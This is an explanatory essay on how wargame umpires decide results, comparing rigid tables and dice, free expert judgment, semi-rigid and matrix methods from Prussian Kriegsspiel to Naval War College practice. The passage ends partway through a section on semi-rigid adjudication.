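# Rigid, free and matrix adjudication in wargames and how they affect outcomes

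## What adjudication decides in a wargame

A wargame is an exercise in which people playing opposed sides make decisions that shape simulated events, then deal with the consequences. Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s. Armed forces, emergency services, businesses and universities now use it to train people, test plans and explore problems that lack good data. Every wargame needs a way to decide what a player's move achieves, such as whether a torpedo hits or a threatened government backs down. Adjudication means deciding those results and what to tell the players about them. The umpire (many handbooks write "adjudicator") is the person, team or AI system that does this, and a ruling is the umpire's decision on one move.

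Umpires' rulings can affect real war plans. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson and his staff umpired a five-month British Army wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), Britain reworked its mobilisation and cross-Channel plans as a result. Umpires, rather than players, determine the speed of such a crossing, based on the data they work with.

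### Players, umpires and the turn

Definitions of a wargame differ mainly over whether they include the players' decisions. The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* adopts the wargame designer Peter Perla's definition, in which no actual forces take part and the sequence of events both affects and depends on the players' decisions. NATO's formal definition covers only the simulation of a military operation under specific rules and data, and the UK Ministry of Defence set it aside because it left out the players' decisions. NATO's own wargaming handbook includes them, along with feedback and friction from the game's mechanics, both of which are largely the umpire's work.

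Players usually sit in groups called cells, one for each side. Blue is the home side, Red is the opponent, and other colours are allies and neutrals. A control group runs the game. It includes a director in overall charge, facilitators who keep the cells to the timetable, analysts who record what the players do and why, and the umpires. McHugh (1966) wrote that a control group could have anywhere from one person to perhaps ninety or more. The Naval War College still takes its definitions of adjudication from his textbook, *Fundamentals of War Gaming*.

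McHugh gave umpires three duties. They enforce the rules, and where no rule applies they stop players from acting unrealistically. For example, if a bridge takes 16 hours to build, they don't let tanks cross it sooner. They evaluate clashes between forces. They also give each side roughly the information a real commander in that position would have, which may be partial or distorted. In the Royal Navy's anti-submarine games of the Second World War, players commanding escort ships watched the board through a screen that restricted their view, and they could not see the U-boats' tracks.

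Each turn, the players study the situation, decide what they want to achieve and choose a course of action. At the Naval War College, each cell then gives the control group a move sheet listing its actions, its reasons and the results it intends. The umpires compare the moves of all sides, taking into account the forces committed, distance and time, and decide what happens. They report the new situation to the cells, often as a mock intelligence briefing, and the next turn begins. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, treats this loop as the essential tempo of a wargame. The loop is the same whether a game advances in fixed time steps or runs continuously.

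Each ruling becomes part of the next situation, so a disputed one is hard to take back. OPAnalytics' *Adjudication*, a set of notes for wargaming courses held in Australia in 2020, lists the obstacles to rewinding a game: players cannot forget what happened the first time, someone whose aggression went badly may turn cautious in the replay, and there is often no time for a replay.

### What a ruling settles, and what it leaves open

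Adjudicators may have to decide whether a team would go through with a plan, as well as whether an attack succeeds. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly on Cold War games played by American policymakers. In one of the few games in which nuclear weapons were used, the Red team, playing the Soviet Union, had written a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency but never got the chance to give it. A member of the audience thought the control group should have asked Red whether it wanted the order carried out, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. On that view, the control group was partly responsible for the nuclear strike.

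McHugh treats the method of picking a winner as a rule separate from adjudication, which a game needs only if its designers want one side to be able to win. According to Turnitsa, umpires typically report tangible effects, such as losses or a completed movement, and leave the players to judge whether their plan is working. Both sides may conclude that they are succeeding, or both that they are failing. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of training slides by the head of the British defence wargaming school, lists seeing "who won and who lost" among the reasons to adjudicate, but adds that learning from failure usually matters more. This fits the earlier accounts well enough if "won" refers to a single engagement.

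Adjudication is also separate from analysis, which the Naval War College makes its own phase after play. Analysts sort the move sheets, notes and surveys into themes and deliver a report within two months to the sponsor, the senior officer or official who asked for the game. The umpire decides what happens if Blue sends the convoy now, while the analyst later examines why Blue sent it and what that implies for the real plan. Analysts still depend on the umpire's records. OPAnalytics warns that a replay of the moves is rarely enough, because it lacks the players' reasoning and the diagnostic records needed to trace an odd result to its source.

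### How a result is reached, and by whom

The Naval War College classifies adjudication by two criteria, the first of which is how the umpire arrives at a result. Under rigid adjudication, the umpire follows predetermined rules, data and procedures, with or without dice. The College compares this to chess. Under free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgment and experience, much like a judge at an art show. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts with the rigid result and can modify or overrule it.

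McHugh compares free, rigid and semi-rigid umpiring using one example, in which a submarine commander manoeuvres skilfully into position and fires a torpedo at a destroyer. The free umpire, perhaps an old submariner, admires the tactics and rules a hit. The rigid umpire notes that the torpedo has an 80 per cent chance of hitting and consults a chance device, which in this case gives a miss. Under the semi-rigid method, the director may let the miss stand, or may award a hit because the commander did a good job or because "it will make a better game if that destroyer is sunk". An umpire with discretion can thus serve the purpose of the game as well as its realism, and McHugh counts this as an advantage of free umpiring.

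The second question is who takes part. In closed adjudication the umpires decide without the players, while in open adjudication the players help to reach the result in something close to a facilitated discussion. (A closed *game* is different, and means that each side sees only the information it would have in reality.) Any answer to this question can be combined with any answer to the first.

| | Closed: umpires decide alone | Open: players are present and take part |
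|---|---|---|
| **Rigid** | Umpires apply tables and dice in a separate room | Two players at a board game look up the result together |
| **Semi-rigid** | Umpires apply the table, and the director may overrule it | The players see the table's result and discuss whether the umpire should change it |
| **Free** | Umpires rule from experience and announce the result | Both sides talk through the likely result with a facilitator |

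A fixed rule leaves players little to discuss, so in a rigid open game they mostly watch the rule being applied. Perhaps for that reason, other writers don't separate how outcomes are decided from whether the process is open to players. The UK Ministry of Defence lists "minimal/consensual" adjudication, by the collective opinion of players and umpires, as a fourth method beside rigid, free and semi-rigid, and Turnitsa puts open adjudication on the same scale as the other three. A single list obscures the fact that a game designer who wants expert judgment still has to decide whether players should hear the experts reach it.

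Matrix games show why the distinction is useful. In a matrix game (the name is unrelated to the payoff matrices of game theory), players argue for and against each action, and its chance of success depends on the balance of argument. The method is plainly open on the second question and mostly free on the first, since no table supplies the chance. In the version Turnitsa describes, the umpire sets it after hearing both sides, while in others the participants estimate it themselves. The last step is rigid, because a die roll decides the result and the players must accept it. Semi-rigid adjudication reverses this order by applying a rule first and then allowing judgment to correct the result.

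### Turning a chance into a result

Adjudication must still turn a stated chance that a torpedo will hit into a hit or a miss. The usual method is to set a target number, the score that a die roll must reach for the move to succeed. If the chance is 80 per cent and high rolls on a ten-sided die are good, eight of the ten faces must mean success, so the target number is 3 and any roll from 3 to 10 succeeds. For a die with *n* equally likely faces and a chance *p*, the target is *n* × (1 − *p*) + 1, here 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3.

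Two ordinary dice need more care, because their totals are not equally likely. Of the 36 possible combinations, one gives a 2 and six give a 7. McHugh mentions tables that give no probabilities and state only that a fighter detects a bomber on a total of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 12. Those totals cover 1 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 29 of the 36 combinations, or 80.6 per cent. This is as close as two dice can come to the 80 per cent that McHugh uses elsewhere for the same detection.

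The same device can choose among several results. In an example from OPAnalytics, a shot has a 12 per cent chance of destroying a vehicle, a 9 per cent chance of immobilising it, a 14 per cent chance of disabling its weapons and a 65 per cent chance of doing none of these. A random number of 0.18321 falls between 0.12 and 0.21, so the vehicle stops moving. Umpires also need to say beforehand what the results mean. Mouat's slides give the example of a 70 per cent chance of success, which leaves open what success would look like and whether failure would be a common setback or a disaster.

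Judgment or data sets the probability of each outcome, and the die roll only selects a result according to those probabilities. A surprising result therefore doesn't show that the ruling was bad, since a shot with an 80 per cent chance of hitting misses one time in five. Someone would have to see the same shot many times to find out whether 80 per cent was the right figure.

### Rulings with no correct answer

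Testers can measure how often a weapon hits. In McHugh's example, a gun that scores 423 hits in 846 firings at a given range has a hit probability of 0.5, and more firings would make the figure more reliable. Test crews may be better trained than wartime crews, though, and McHugh quotes a complaint from 1908 that officers got "exaggerated ideas" of firearms from watching target practice. But there is at least a way to show that a figure in the table is wrong.

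Suppose Blue sends a fleet to deter an invasion. There are no repeated trials of that crisis to show how often this works. If no invasion comes, the fleet may have prevented it, or the other side may never have meant to invade, and even watching the real event would not show which. Burns and colleagues report that umpires in deterrence games persistently struggle to determine what the players were trying to deter and whether their actions affected the adversary's choices. Physical attacks are relatively easy to adjudicate. Effects on public opinion are hard, in large part because no rules or tables exist for the impact of information operations. Mouat classes politics, morale, influence and cyber operations as "unmeasurable".

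An umpire's stated chances cannot be checked against history, because players make their own choices and after a turn or two are in a situation that never occurred. Even when a real crisis resembles the game, one event provides very little evidence about whether a stated chance was right. If the umpire gave a coup a 30 per cent chance and a coup then happens, the 30 per cent may still have been correct. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a wargame can illustrate what is plausible but not what is probable, and that a single run may lead people to false conclusions.

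Some practitioners think that this matters less than it seems. Pete Pellegrino, a speaker at the 2022 forum, argued that people should concentrate on the players' decisions rather than the adjudicated output. But Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, finds that the common methods break down on novel problems such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, where experience and data are scarce. Downes-Martin blames both the assumption that umpires are impartial controllers, when in fact they are dominant players, and the choice to make the players' decisions the game's primary output. Downes-Martin's argument is stronger, at least for games that run over several turns, because players base their decisions on what the umpire has told them, so a mistaken ruling in the second turn affects their decisions in the third.

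Umpires therefore work to other standards. OPAnalytics asks for rulings that are plausible and timely, and says that "plausible" may mean only that the players accept them as reasonable. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper that applies wargaming practice to evaluations judged by AI, cites the German armed forces' handbook's requirement that rulings be quick, consistent and transparently communicated, so that players keep their confidence in the game. Consistency is the easiest of these to measure without knowing the right answer, because a researcher can give the same moves to two umpires, or to one umpire twice, and count the rulings that differ.

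## Rigid adjudication by tables, dice and models

In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a junior officer in the Prussian army, published rules for a wargame that his father had begun. English-speaking writers call it Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame". The king ordered a set for every regiment. Players wrote orders for imaginary troops, and an umpire moved blocks across a map to represent them and threw dice to work out the damage when troops fought. Whether the umpire uses a rulebook or a computer, rigid adjudication still has much the same parts: movement rates, a table of effects, usually a source of chance, and a running record of losses.

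Schuurman (2017), in *Models of war 1770–1830*, credits a designer named Opiz with using dice before Reisswitz. Opiz argued in 1806 that nobody could imitate war without chance. Venturini, by contrast, wanted results to depend only on the players' choices. Aretin accepted that luck mattered in real war but left dice out to keep the game manageable, and he complained in 1830 that a single throw could ruin the cleverest manoeuvre. A fixed rule always gives the same attack the same result, or the same odds if the game uses dice.

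### A cavalry charge under the 1824 rules

Each turn represented two minutes. In that time a cavalry squadron could cover 400 paces of open ground, 250 paces of light forest or 100 paces uphill. The umpire measured distances on the map with dividers, at a scale of 400 paces to one Prussian decimal inch. Each unit had points that set how much damage it could absorb. A squadron of 90 riders had 60 points, so each point lost represented 1.5 riders. An infantry half-battalion of 450 men had 90 points, or five men to a point.

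Suppose a squadron charges a half-battalion standing in the open 800 paces away. Muskets reached about 400 paces, so the squadron crosses the first half of the distance unharmed in one turn. In the second turn the infantry fires, and the umpire throws one of Reisswitz's five special dice, the one for line infantry in the open. Each face has several numbers for different situations. If the result is 10 points, the umpire moves the squadron's pin ten dots down a printed table of losses, showing that 15 riders have fallen and 75 reach the infantry.

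Terrain can matter more than the dice throw. If the last 400 paces ran uphill, the squadron would need four turns to cross them. At 10 points a turn, it would lose 40 points, or 60 riders, and only 30 would arrive.

For hand-to-hand fighting, the umpire used a different die for each set of odds (even, 3:2, 3:1 and 4:1). The umpire recorded infantry losses and also showed them on the map. Once a half-battalion had lost 15 points, or 75 men, the umpire replaced its block with a shorter one, which left a gap in the line that enemy troops could pass through. At 45 points the umpire removed the block, because a unit that had lost half its men had usually fled.

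Even this game left a great deal to the umpire, who decided how troops would understand an order and could forbid unrealistic moves. Schuurman calls the umpire a "rule sink" because the umpire handled whatever the rules did not cover, which let the rulebook stay short. The Kriegsspiel that later writers call rigid therefore had fixed rules for damage but gave the umpire wide discretion over much of the rest.

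### From special dice to combat results tables

Officers had to update the rules as weapons changed. In *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, Henning (2021) collected 18 sets of rules that Prussian officers published between 1824 and 1903. Wilhelm von Tschischwitz's 1862 version was 21 pages long, compared with 71 for Reisswitz's. It replaced the special dice with ordinary ones and added tables that turned each roll into a result. It also extended the range of infantry fire from 400 paces to 900, because the army had replaced its muskets with breech-loading rifles. With everything else unchanged, the squadron in the example would now be under fire for all 800 paces and would lose 30 riders instead of 15.

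Board wargames still use such tables, called combat results tables. In a common design, the columns are strength ratios, the rows are die rolls, and each cell gives an outcome such as "defender retreats". An attacker with 12 strength points against a defender with 4 uses the 3:1 column. Many games round the ratio in the defender's favour, so an attacker with 11 points uses the 2:1 column and has noticeably worse odds. Designers add modifiers to the roll for terrain, surprise or leadership.

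### Attrition and salvo equations

An equation can do the work of a table when the forces vary too much for a table to list every case. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations in which each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. They suit long exchanges of fire. They suit modern naval combat less well, because one volley of missiles can destroy a fleet. For that case Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed salvo equations. The simplest gives the number of ships that side B loses to one salvo from side A:

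*ships lost by B* = (*m* × *A* − *d* × *B*) / *h*

*A* and *B* are the numbers of ships on each side, *m* is the number of missiles from each attacking ship that would hit if none were shot down, *d* is the number that each defending ship can shoot down, and *h* is the number of hits that puts a ship out of action. Suppose four ships, each with six accurate missiles, attack five ships that can each shoot down three missiles and are each disabled by two hits. The defenders shoot down 15 of the 24 missiles, and the remaining 9 disable 4.5 of the five ships.

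The fleet loses two ships if each defender can shoot down four missiles, and none if each can shoot down five. The arithmetic is exact in each case, but the result depends almost entirely on *d*, the number of missiles each defender can shoot down, and a navy that has never fought such a battle has to estimate it.

### Simulating a whole campaign

A campaign contains too many engagements for umpires to calculate by hand. STORM, the Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model, is an American computer simulation of war on land, at sea, in the air and in space, including supply, maintenance and weather. It has random elements, so two runs with the same orders can end differently. At the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues summarise, Charles Starkey of the company Group W described a project that uses STORM to adjudicate a wargame. Players give orders by pointing and clicking, and the simulation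 normally advances 12 hours before they give new ones. STORM could simulate 30 days of ground combat in seconds, with up to ten brigades on each side.

STORM calculates ground losses with Attrition Calibration (ATCAL), a method developed by the US Army's Center for Army Analysis. Analysts first run a much more detailed model of an imaginary 48-hour engagement under given conditions. They record which weapons destroyed which targets and how much ammunition each side used, and ATCAL turns those figures into coefficients. ATCAL then applies the coefficients to the forces that meet in the game to calculate their losses and ammunition use. The result of a brigade battle therefore depends on the detailed model and the estimates of weapon performance used in it. The coefficients may not fit a battle fought under different conditions from the 48-hour engagement.

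Fast adjudication lets researchers play a game many times. Starkey's team ran a 30-game tournament in which an expert wargamer faced a person who had advice from an AI system. Early on, the unaided expert lost 94 aircraft and the opponent lost one. This result does not show whether the advice would be good in a real war or only in STORM.

### The case for rigid rules

Supporters of rigid adjudication argue that the same inputs give the same odds, that umpires have less room for bias, and that anyone can check a ruling afterwards. If all three claims are true, a difference between two games comes from the players' plans or from the dice, and the sponsor learns something about the plans.

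Consistency is the easiest claim to defend for rigid adjudication, but it applies only after the umpire has settled the inputs. Reisswitz provided one die for artillery firing in good conditions and another for bad conditions, so two umpires who disagreed about the conditions would get different odds from the same rules. STORM avoids part of this problem by accepting only orders in a set form, but a person still has to translate an order such as "harass the convoy". Consistent odds can also be wrong, since an incorrect figure produces the same error every time. In a comparison of two plans, a constant error may still do less harm than an umpire whose standards drift, unless the error favours one of the plans.

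The claim that tables prevent bias is weaker, because people still use judgment to choose the numbers. They usually do so before anyone makes a move, which protects players from an umpire who likes one side's style or gives way to a general. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes meetings at the US Naval War College where military and scientific experts discuss the best available data and agree on probabilities for common engagements, which umpires then look up during games. In the College's Halsey Alfa programme, some table entries come from earlier student games, so an umpire's old ruling can become part of a table. A table that overrates missile defence can spoil every game that uses it, not just the games run by one mistaken umpire.

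Rulings are easy to check when the rules are simple. A player who disputes the loss of 15 riders can recheck the distance, the die and the position of the pin. Expert umpires' rulings are harder to check. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the Naval War College, told the 2022 forum that experts also follow rules, but internal ones that come from personal experience and differ greatly between people. Large simulations are easier to check than experts, but much less so than simple rules. To check a loss under ATCAL, someone would have to trace the coefficients back through the detailed model, which few players could do during a game. Even a successful check shows only that the umpire applied the rule correctly, and the rule itself may be wrong.

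All three claims also assume that there are data to put in the table. Craig Koerner of Halsey Alfa gave the forum the example of a headquarters so overwhelmed by events that it overlooks a vulnerable enemy unit. He said nobody knows how to work out the effect and called it "incredibly hard to model". Experts may not do better. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really explain how to repel 20 bombers from the sea, because nobody has much experience of it. Without data, an expert may also be guessing, but can at least rule on a case that no table covers.

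### Meckel's objections

If the rules omit something, it has no effect on the result, however important it would be in war. Jakob Meckel, a Prussian lieutenant and veteran of the 1870 war against France, made this point in 1873. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes his example, in which three platoons attack two across open ground. The defenders hold a strong position and shoot down a third of the attackers as they approach. Under the traditional rules, the fight is now two platoons against two, and the attackers have a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd, because the attackers' morale would suffer long before they had lost a third of their men. He thought young officers who learned from such games would take "a world of illusions" into battle.

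Meckel also complained that the rules stopped umpires from using their expertise and passing it on to the players, and that they forced every battle into the same pattern. He thought calculating losses slowed the game without making it much more realistic. He added that few officers were willing to learn such complicated rules, so the army was short of capable umpires just as demand for the game was rising.

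To remedy this, Meckel divided the attack into rounds. After each round, the umpire would consider the attackers' losses and morale, then choose which column of the table to use for the next throw. As an attack faltered, the umpire could lower its chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest". Schuurman thinks this may well have made the game more realistic but almost certainly did not make it faster.

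Henning found that 16 of the 18 Prussian rulesets used dice, one left the choice to the umpire and one did without them. Meckel's rules of 1875 emphasised dice several times. Later histories often describe the 1870s as the decade when umpires gave up dice, but that was true of Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who abandoned both dice and tables in 1876, and not of most Prussian rulesets.

The platoon example is a good objection to the rules Meckel was criticizing but a weaker one to rules in general, because a designer could add a morale test, as many modern board games do. But critics will then find something else missing, and every addition makes the game slower and the umpire's job harder to learn. Meckel's complaints about time and training are therefore stronger objections to rigid adjudication than the platoon example is.

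Fixed rules also affect how people play. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, Kriegsspiel became more competitive over the years, and many players began to exploit the rules to win instead of using the game to study military problems. The International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules* advises today's hobby players not to read the rules, for much the same reason. This discourages them from exploiting the tables, but players who haven't read the rules can't check whether the umpire followed them.

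### Do computers make adjudication more rigorous?

Computers largely remove the slowness that Meckel complained about, since a program can check every unit's morale and supplies in moments. Compton and colleagues, who work in the Naval War College's wargaming department, deny that using a computer in itself makes adjudication more rigorous. A model of a future war needs assumptions about untested weapons and about how the enemy will behave. Small errors in these assumptions can build up across thousands of ships, aircraft and vehicles over several days of fighting. The output may still look scientific, and people tend to accept a computer's result where they would argue with a human umpire. Players may then learn to beat the model instead of the enemy, and commanders may change real war plans as a result.

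Compton and colleagues, like Pellegrino, care more about the players' decisions than about the adjudicated output, so they see little need for more precise results. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, took a similar view at the 2022 forum. Players may decide differently in a real war, even if they hold the same jobs in real life, and he thinks this uncertainty matters far more than any error in the combat model.

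Supporters of computer adjudication believe that data and algorithms would make game outcomes more valid, and some accuse the Naval War College of ignoring modern data science. In a large game at the College, players can submit hundreds of orders in a single move, and the umpires may have two hours to deal with them, which is too little time to examine each one carefully. A computer, they argue, can apply the same rules to every order, and do it again the next day with a different plan.

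Compton and colleagues are right that precision is not accuracy. A salvo equation that gives a loss of 4.5 ships is no more reliable than the estimate that each ship can shoot down three missiles. Their claim that a human umpire's reasoning is transparent is less convincing, because it is transparent only if the umpire explains it, and Pellegrino told the forum that players and umpires at the College may never meet. Players can question a published equation more easily than an unexplained ruling, though not if the equation is in code they cannot see. The argument about precision also doesn't count against using computers for consistency, which matters whenever a sponsor wants to compare plans across many games.

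The two sides agree more on what a model should do than on whether its results should be final. Before a game, Compton and colleagues would simulate likely engagements, such as submarines against mines, and give the umpires a range of probable results to draw on. During play, they would also use models to determine which forces can detect each other, because that depends mostly on the physics of the sensors.

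## Free adjudication by expert umpires, and the semi-rigid compromise

In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian general staff officer, published a wargame in which an umpire decided every fight from experience, without dice or tables of losses. Most later German wargames used this method, now known as free adjudication, and other armies adopted it. Schuurman notes that an anonymous author in Zürich had already published a free wargame for militia officers in 1840, and Verdy wrote that his own wargame club had made similar changes nearly 20 years before he published his game.

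### What Verdy kept and what he dropped

Verdy took the idea from staff rides, exercises in which officers went over real ground and commanded imaginary troops. They handed their written orders to an umpire, who decided the results without fixed rules but had to give reasons in the discussion afterwards. Verdy realised that the same method would work indoors with a general staff map in place of the ground.

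Verdy kept much of Reisswitz's arrangement. The two sides sat in separate rooms, and the umpire gave each a description of the situation and a mission. The umpire still measured marches with a rod and ruler. Once opposing troops came within sight, play went turn by turn on written orders. Verdy dropped the detailed rules along with the dice and tables, and replaced the special pieces with matches.

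Verdy's book describes one imaginary game near Leipzig from start to finish and contains no manual. An eastern division has fallen back on the city, and a small detachment of infantry, cavalry and artillery must protect its left flank and scout the town of Zwenkau. A western detachment is advancing to support an attack on Leipzig at nine in the morning. Verdy describes each order and ruling and then comments on it, often explaining what the commander should have done instead. This criticism required an experienced officer, although a table could have supplied the losses.

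Verdy preferred judgment to tables partly because he hoped to attract officers who found the tables and rules daunting. He also thought command itself required judgment. In his *Studies on Troop Leadership* of 1873–74, he wrote that an officer in battle never knows for certain whether to follow a rule or make an exception, and so must be skilled at weighing rules against circumstances. The army was then developing mission tactics, under which a superior sets the goal and the officer on the spot chooses the means. Schuurman thinks free rules suited this training better than rigid ones. These are good reasons for teaching officers with a free game, but they don't show that an umpire predicts losses better than a table does.

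The game also needed a very good umpire. In 1884 a reviewer of the English translation wrote in The Spectator that the game's value depended "almost entirely on the genius of the umpire", and that good umpires were probably as rare as good commanders. German writers concluded that the General Staff could play the free game, while ordinary regiments might do better with a rigid one. Some officers preferred the free game because it was less tedious. The American general Farrand Sayre observed that the rigid game had strained even the Germans' patience, and that "we have less patience than the Germans".

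### 683 orders in a move

A large modern game has too many orders for one umpire, so the Naval War College uses a separate cell of experts. Pete Pellegrino described this cell at the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues summarise. The experts usually sit together in one room, grouped by type of warfare or by region, or arranged as if they were the commanders directly below the players.

The umpires receive orders through software that resembles email with maps. They first sort the orders and put them in sequence, which can take a third of the time available. Next, they work out where Blue and Red forces would meet, then debate what would happen. Finally, they decide what each side would know about it and send each cell a situation report.

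In the Global 14B game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and the umpires turned them into 214 pieces of feedback. At two moves a day, umpires normally have about two hours to adjudicate each move. If sorting the orders takes 40 minutes, a single umpire could spend about seven seconds on each order in the remaining 80 minutes, and ten umpires working in parallel could spend about 70 seconds on each. They therefore have to judge the broad pattern of a battle instead of working through it order by order, which Pellegrino thinks people do fairly well. It is hard to find more time in a five-day game because briefings take up most of the first and last days. Playing one move a day would give the umpires longer but risk tiring both players and experts.

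The players are usually unhappy with the report. They know only their own side's orders, and when the result contradicts their expectations, they conclude that the umpires don't know what they are doing. The umpires often think the same of the players. Pellegrino calls this "SME-on-SME violence" (SME stands for subject-matter expert). Some players stop taking the game seriously.

Pellegrino's point that experts also follow rules, though internal ones, helps explain these disputes. A submariner and an escort commander may both reason carefully about the same torpedo attack and reach different results because experience has taught them different rules. Nearly all of that experience comes from peacetime. If Pellegrino is right, a free game has as many rules as a rigid one, but nobody can read them before play starts, and they change whenever a different expert umpires.

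More time can reduce some of these problems. The US Navy Warfare Development Command runs games by email, giving players two weeks to plan each move and umpires two weeks to adjudicate it. Will Startin, who designs the games, told the forum that the umpires ask players to clarify unclear orders. A lead adjudicator then checks that the rulings are fair and that the umpires can explain the assumptions and documents behind them. Hasty and unexplained rulings are therefore partly caused by the five-day schedule, and a sponsor who can wait a month for each move can avoid many of them.

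### Are umpires the dominant players?

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the College, raises a problem that extra time would not solve. His 2013 article in the Naval War College Review is about discovery games, which people play to learn something new about an unfamiliar problem. In a tactical game, physics and the record of past battles limit what could happen. The umpire picks one of the possible results, either by dice or by choosing the one that gives the players the most useful problem. No such record exists for an information campaign during a regional nuclear war, so the umpires must decide what could happen, what did happen and what each side finds out about it, in effect writing the rules during the game.

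That is why Downes-Martin calls umpires the dominant players. They generally know no more about a new problem than the other players. If their expert advisers know more, he asks why those experts aren't playing. An umpire who chooses a result to set the players a useful problem must also guess how they will respond, which is one of the things the game is meant to reveal.

He thinks experience may make matters worse. He cites research by psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which the least competent quarter of participants placed themselves in the second-highest quarter. He also cites research which found that older and more experienced people tend to overestimate their control over events that involve chance. Senior umpires may therefore feel sure of themselves on problems where their experience is of little use. These studies make his worry reasonable, but they did not test umpires,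 so they cannot show how often umpires are overconfident in wargames.

Downes-Martin also argues that analysts should look for the beliefs behind players' decisions. People are poor at predicting what they would do with different information, so a decision in a game is weak evidence of what the same person would do in a real crisis. Beliefs tend to survive contrary evidence, so he expects players to carry them into real life. He wants analysts to treat players' stated reasons only as clues, because experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often give wrong explanations for their choices while being convinced that they are right.

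To find these beliefs, he would run the exercise as a signalling game. Each cell records the message it means to send, the reaction it wants and what it believes about itself and the others. The other cells record the message they think they received. If Blue withdraws its ships to show restraint and Red thinks Blue is protecting them before an attack, analysts can learn something about Red's beliefs from the mismatch, even if Red's players explain their next decision badly. The umpires would answer the same questions, and analysts would study them as they study the players. A 2009 deterrence game that the College ran with US Strategic Command used this design for the players but not for the umpires.

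Defenders of free umpiring can accept much of this. Somebody has to decide how the game world works, and a designer who writes a table has the same power as an umpire but uses it before the game starts. Some questions also seem too complicated for a table. Turnitsa points out that a good plan often avoids attrition and attacks whatever will make the enemy fail. He thinks that probably no game system can judge whether a player has correctly identified that weak point, so people will still have to interpret the results. On this view, the umpires' power is a reason to study them, as Downes-Martin proposes, rather than replace them. Startin's team already treats its control group as a player and has built in checks on it.

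Robert Rubel, then a dean at the College, suggested to Downes-Martin that the experts are not playing because players have too little time to deal with every subject. If a game is about naval strategy, its designer may leave logistics and cyber operations to experts in the control group. Downes-Martin replied that these side issues could then dominate the game, because the people handling them are the dominant players. A designer can limit this danger by restricting how far a ruling on a side issue may change the main situation.

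The criticism that umpires know too little is harder to answer. Participants at the 2022 forum agreed that adjudication should produce plausible results, not predictions, so that players have a sensible situation to plan from. This is a good defence when the sponsor wants to see how officers handle a surprise, but not when the sponsor wants to know whether an information campaign would work, because the umpires only guessed whether it succeeded in the game.

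Downes-Martin's case for beliefs as the main output is weaker than his case about umpires. The research he cites shows that people hold on to beliefs after seeing evidence against them. It doesn't show that a belief someone displays in a game will guide that person in a real crisis years later, which Downes-Martin presents as a hypothesis. Analysts would also still need to study players' decisions, because they would have to infer the beliefs largely from what players did and how they read each other's moves.

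Decisions can also be useful without predicting anything. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers playing a wargame considered that American carriers might appear on the flank of Admiral Nagumo's force, but discounted the possibility. In the battle, the carriers did appear there. Rubel cited this as an example of a game producing a situation worth studying. Downes-Martin accepted the example and added that the analysts should have identified and challenged the beliefs that led senior officers to dismiss the danger.

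### The hand wave

Umpires can also make mistakes about things they could have checked. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a CNA report that catalogues the ways professional wargames fail, includes an essay by Rubel on what wargamers call the "hand wave". This is when an umpire lets something happen that breaks the laws of physics or the rules of the game, usually because the umpire is looking at events too broadly to notice the obstacle.

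In Rubel's example, umpires assume that a brigade of marines can join up with its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that it can. Umpires may also skip the detailed supply calculations or overrate a weapon. They can make the opposite error too, by forbidding something that real forces could do. Later moves build on the mistake. If the brigade lands two days too early, the enemy also has to respond too early, and a senior officer who reads the final report may learn only that the landing succeeded.

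Rubel describes a related problem, in which an umpire tells a Blue commander what percentage of the force was lost but not why. There may be no time to explain, or the umpire may have no better explanation than "professional judgment". Players who ask for more are told to keep out of the "tactical weeds". Rubel denies that this is a fair imitation of the fog of war, because the information is missing because of how the game is run. The commander has to guess why the plan failed, and analysts may then draw lessons from a next move based on a wrong guess.

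Umpires also jump ahead in time when a game is running late. They have to assume what the players would have decided in the skipped days, and Rubel thinks the game then becomes a story told by the umpires. Splitting the game into separate episodes keeps it on schedule, but often leaves the participants discussing events they did not cause.

Some hand waves are justified. If a game explores equipment that does not exist yet, nobody can calculate exactly how the equipment will perform, and the game can't continue unless the umpires assume something. Rubel accepts such assumptions as long as the umpires record the important ones and the analysts take them into account. This is sensible but hard to do for hundreds of orders in two hours. The umpires would have to decide quickly which assumptions were important, and they may miss the most dangerous ones because they don't notice making them.

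Formal models contain hidden assumptions as well. Rubel recalls a student game that used a computer model, the Rand Strategic Assessment System. After Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results, the staff investigated and found that the model rated Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effective at night, a figure that dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. An umpire who had flown with the new equipment would probably have avoided that mistake. But once the staff had found the figure, they could correct it for every later game, whereas an umpire's unspoken assumption may leave no recorded figure to correct.

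### Rules first, judgment second

Semi-rigid adjudication, in which the umpire may overrule the result the rules give, is most useful when only part of a problem is well understood, as in most naval battles.

The Naval War College has run Halsey Alfa, a research programme for student officers, since 2003. The students play both sides of a war between the US Navy and a strong maritime opponent in the Pacific, set one to three years in the future. Craig Koerner told the forum that all teams have equal access to most of the tables, which are spreadsheets. The tables draw on earlier student games, real operations, exercises, equipment tests, campaign studies and intelligence. The umpires assess every shot, singly or in groups.

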